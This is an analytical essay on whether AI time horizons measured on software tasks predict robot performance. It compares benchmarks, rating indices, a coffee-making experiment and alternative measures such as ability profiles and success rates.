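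How far coding skill carries over to robots also depends on the tools people provide. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested language models with several kinds of control, from direct motor commands to abstract instructions. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a test in which 12 leading models wrote programs for robots. Even the best failed without ready-made functions, and none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. Much stronger models have come out since.

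### When robot skill pulled away

Coding and robot control have recently become less closely linked among the best models. The leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points to the top rating in eight days, while specialized robot models stayed on the slower trend.

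Playground fitted a line to the models released before October, then checked where the newer ones fell. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the rating its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, which multiplies its odds by about three. Also accounting for general intelligence scores barely changed either gap.

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Google's models gained more in coding between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, from 64 to 84, but their robot rating rose by only 70 points.

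Playground suspects that some companies now train their models specifically to control robots, but acknowledges that public results can't confirm this. If they do, robot skill can improve quickly without much change in a model's software horizon. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits when progress looks rapid and worth measuring. The correlation and the jump would be more convincing if a group that doesn't sell such evaluations reproduced them.

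Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that ratings like this index measure the chance of beating a rival, which need not be proportional to ability. A model that almost always outscores another on a coding test may be only slightly better at coding. Likewise, the index doesn't measure how much work a robot can do. The leading model has 100-to-1 odds of beating π0, but it completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots.

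*具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪科技 (Sina Tech), reports that the two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both scored zero for handling objects on another test, Robots' Last Exam. The test covers ten workplace settings, with jobs such as making milk tea and working a till. A rating based on wins can still separate two models when one does slightly less badly, but a time horizon can't be calculated from zeros.

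### Chess, long texts and coffee

In 2025, when the best software horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* asked why AI had not automated most shorter tasks. One of its answers is that a horizon measured in one domain gives little information about work in others. It cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu implying that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, and that today's would have horizons of decades. The conversion from playing strength to human time is speculative, but those early programs clearly couldn't do other kinds of work that take a person a day.

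Epoch AI also points to OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. People completed about 73% of its computer tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI completed just over 40%. At the same time, models could find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

Many jobs also require knowledge of the particular people or place involved. A model can write an email in seconds, but it may not know the sender's schedule or what two colleagues agreed over lunch. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by the group Grid Robotics, gives an example from housework, in which a robot needs to know its owner's preferences to decide where a cup belongs. Timing a person putting away cups in their own kitchen leaves out the time they spent learning where the cups go.

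These examples mostly show large gaps between domains, which a conversion factor could correct if the gaps were constant. Inversions, such as the one between turning a key and inspecting a pipe, are a more serious problem. So is an order of difficulty that varies between systems, as Gao and colleagues found with ManiLadder.

The two-minute horizon for making coffee probably wasn't measured on a robot. In the LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a man in London sent photos of his home to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and followed its instructions. At one point, Claude mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press.

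A reader's comment on the post turned the attempt into a horizon. The reader counted three mistakes that needed human help and guessed that an experienced person would take seven minutes, which makes one failure every 2.3 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is

$$\ln 2 \times 2.3 \approx 1.6 \text{ minutes}$$

The 95% confidence interval is 33 seconds to eight minutes. Kwa's figure of about two minutes is for the same model, so it probably comes from this or a similar estimate. If it does, it measures how well Claude recognized objects and planned, because a person did all the handling. A robot would also have to grip the kettle and pour without spilling.

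Other readers tried the task with newer models, and later releases didn't always do better. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one possible error, and Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. One reader reported that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed badly. These were single attempts in different kitchens, so they are weak evidence about any one model, but they suggest that a model that is good at software may still be bad at finding the power button on a coffee machine.

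Lewis's general explanation is that one scale describes people fairly well because their brains are alike, and another describes language models fairly well because they are alike too, but the two scales match poorly. He gives the example of a bat, which would find human vision astonishing and human sonar atrocious. Robots may fit a common scale even less well than language models do, since a delivery drone and a pair of robotic arms have far less in common than two chatbots.

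### What each alternative keeps and loses

Researchers have several ways to avoid putting software and physical tasks on a single scale of human completion time:

| Alternative | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Use horizons only for software | A familiar unit and a record back to 2019 | Any information about robots |
| Measure one horizon per domain | A familiar unit | Direct comparison between domains |
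| Report a profile of abilities | Each system's strengths and weaknesses | A single ranking |
| Estimate difficulty from machine results | An order of difficulty that fits the machines | A unit with an everyday meaning |
| Report success rates with speed and cost | What a buyer needs to know about each task | Predictions for untested tasks |

Limiting time horizons to software is the safest choice, and METR already warns against applying its figures more widely. But even "software" may be too broad. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that requires judgment, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments for METR.

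Separate horizons are useful where tasks of the same kind come in many lengths, such as folding one garment or a basketful. It is hard to decide how broad each domain should be. "Physical work" is too broad if it includes both the key and the table from the invented example. Nobody spends an hour turning a key, so "turning keys" is too narrow to supply the longer tasks needed to fit a curve. Each domain also needs its own set of tasks and people to time on them, and METR's software suite alone has 228 tasks.

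A profile would show that one of the two hypothetical robots is good with keys and the other with tables. Someone with many doors to unlock could then choose the right one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes nine dimensions and separates the model's ability from the whole system's performance. The distinction matters because tests of GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo differed in the number of actions and the sources of task knowledge they allowed. A profile still gives a clear ranking if one system is better on every dimension. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts.

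Estimating difficulty from machine results needs no human times at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in this way, using a formula close to METR's:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark scores. It reports that the top capability score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no meaning outside the index. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

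For METR's software tasks, this approach changes little apart from the unit. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability from its successes and failures, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons. With robots, the approach could handle an inversion in the order of difficulty if all machines shared it. If the order differs between machines, a formula with one ability per system can't match every machine's order, and the resulting scores again depend on the mix of tasks. ManiLadder's Attained Level had this problem when GPT-6 Astra scored zero despite doing better than π0.5 at three of the four levels.

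Researchers could also use a familiar unit other than time. Nguyen and Fithian call the general method "capability anchoring" and mention an older example, the Lexile scale for reading. They don't propose a unit for robotics. The gap between a peg and its hole might work as a unit for insertion tasks, but it has no obvious equivalent for laundry.

Plain success rates require the fewest assumptions, especially when they come with speed and cost. An NVIDIA leaderboard lists each robot policy's success rate beside the speed and smoothness of its movements. A buyer could reasonably prefer either BiMind v0.5, which succeeded in 49% of attempts and moved its gripper at 5.4 centimeters a second, or Praxis-1, which succeeded in 46% and moved its gripper at 6.7.

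The cost per completed task can depend heavily on the success rate. Playground calculates that if the leading language model completed nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest tasks instead of one in ten, this cost would drop from $115 to about $12, even with no change in the cost per attempt.

Success rates can also show progress over time. Mertens and colleagues report that models' success rate on text-based tasks that take people about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. But rates can't rise above 100%, and a robot's rate for folding towels doesn't predict its rate for shirts. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking milestones instead of a single number. For robots, one milestone might be opening a door with an unfamiliar key.

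### Reading a software horizon as a robot forecast

A time horizon measured on software tasks can't be applied directly to a robot. Recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. But in simulated tests by Artificial Analysis, language models almost always failed to put a dish in a rack, which takes a person about five seconds. If the software horizon applied to physical work, a robot controlled by one of these recent models would almost never fail at this task.

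A factor for converting software horizons into physical ones would be very uncertain, because both figures behind it are. In late 2025 the top software horizon was four hours and 49 minutes, about 145 times the two-minute figure for coffee. If that ratio stayed constant, a software horizon of 40 hours would correspond to about 17 minutes of making coffee. However, combining the extreme ends of the two figures' confidence intervals gives factors from about 14 to 2,200. Both figures are unlikely to be that far off at once, but even a much narrower range would make the forecast nearly useless. The forecast would also assume that the model can use a person's hands.

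The assumed growth rate matters just as much. A time horizon on physical tasks would have to double almost eight times to grow from two minutes to eight hours. That would take about two and a half years at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports for software, but about nine years at the 14-month doubling time of Tesla's driving software.

Factors besides robots' slow practice also suggest that the two kinds of work will progress at different speeds. Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and robot technology every one to four years. It adds that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of robots. So even an accurate forecast of what one robot can do would not show when robots will do most physical work.

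Forecasts based on past robot progress can also underestimate future progress. According to Playground, the leading system's odds against π0 grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast far too low for the new models. But the recent five-week doubling can't replace the 3.6 or 14 months in the calculation above, because it applies to the odds of outscoring another system, which can double even if the robot can't do longer tasks than before.
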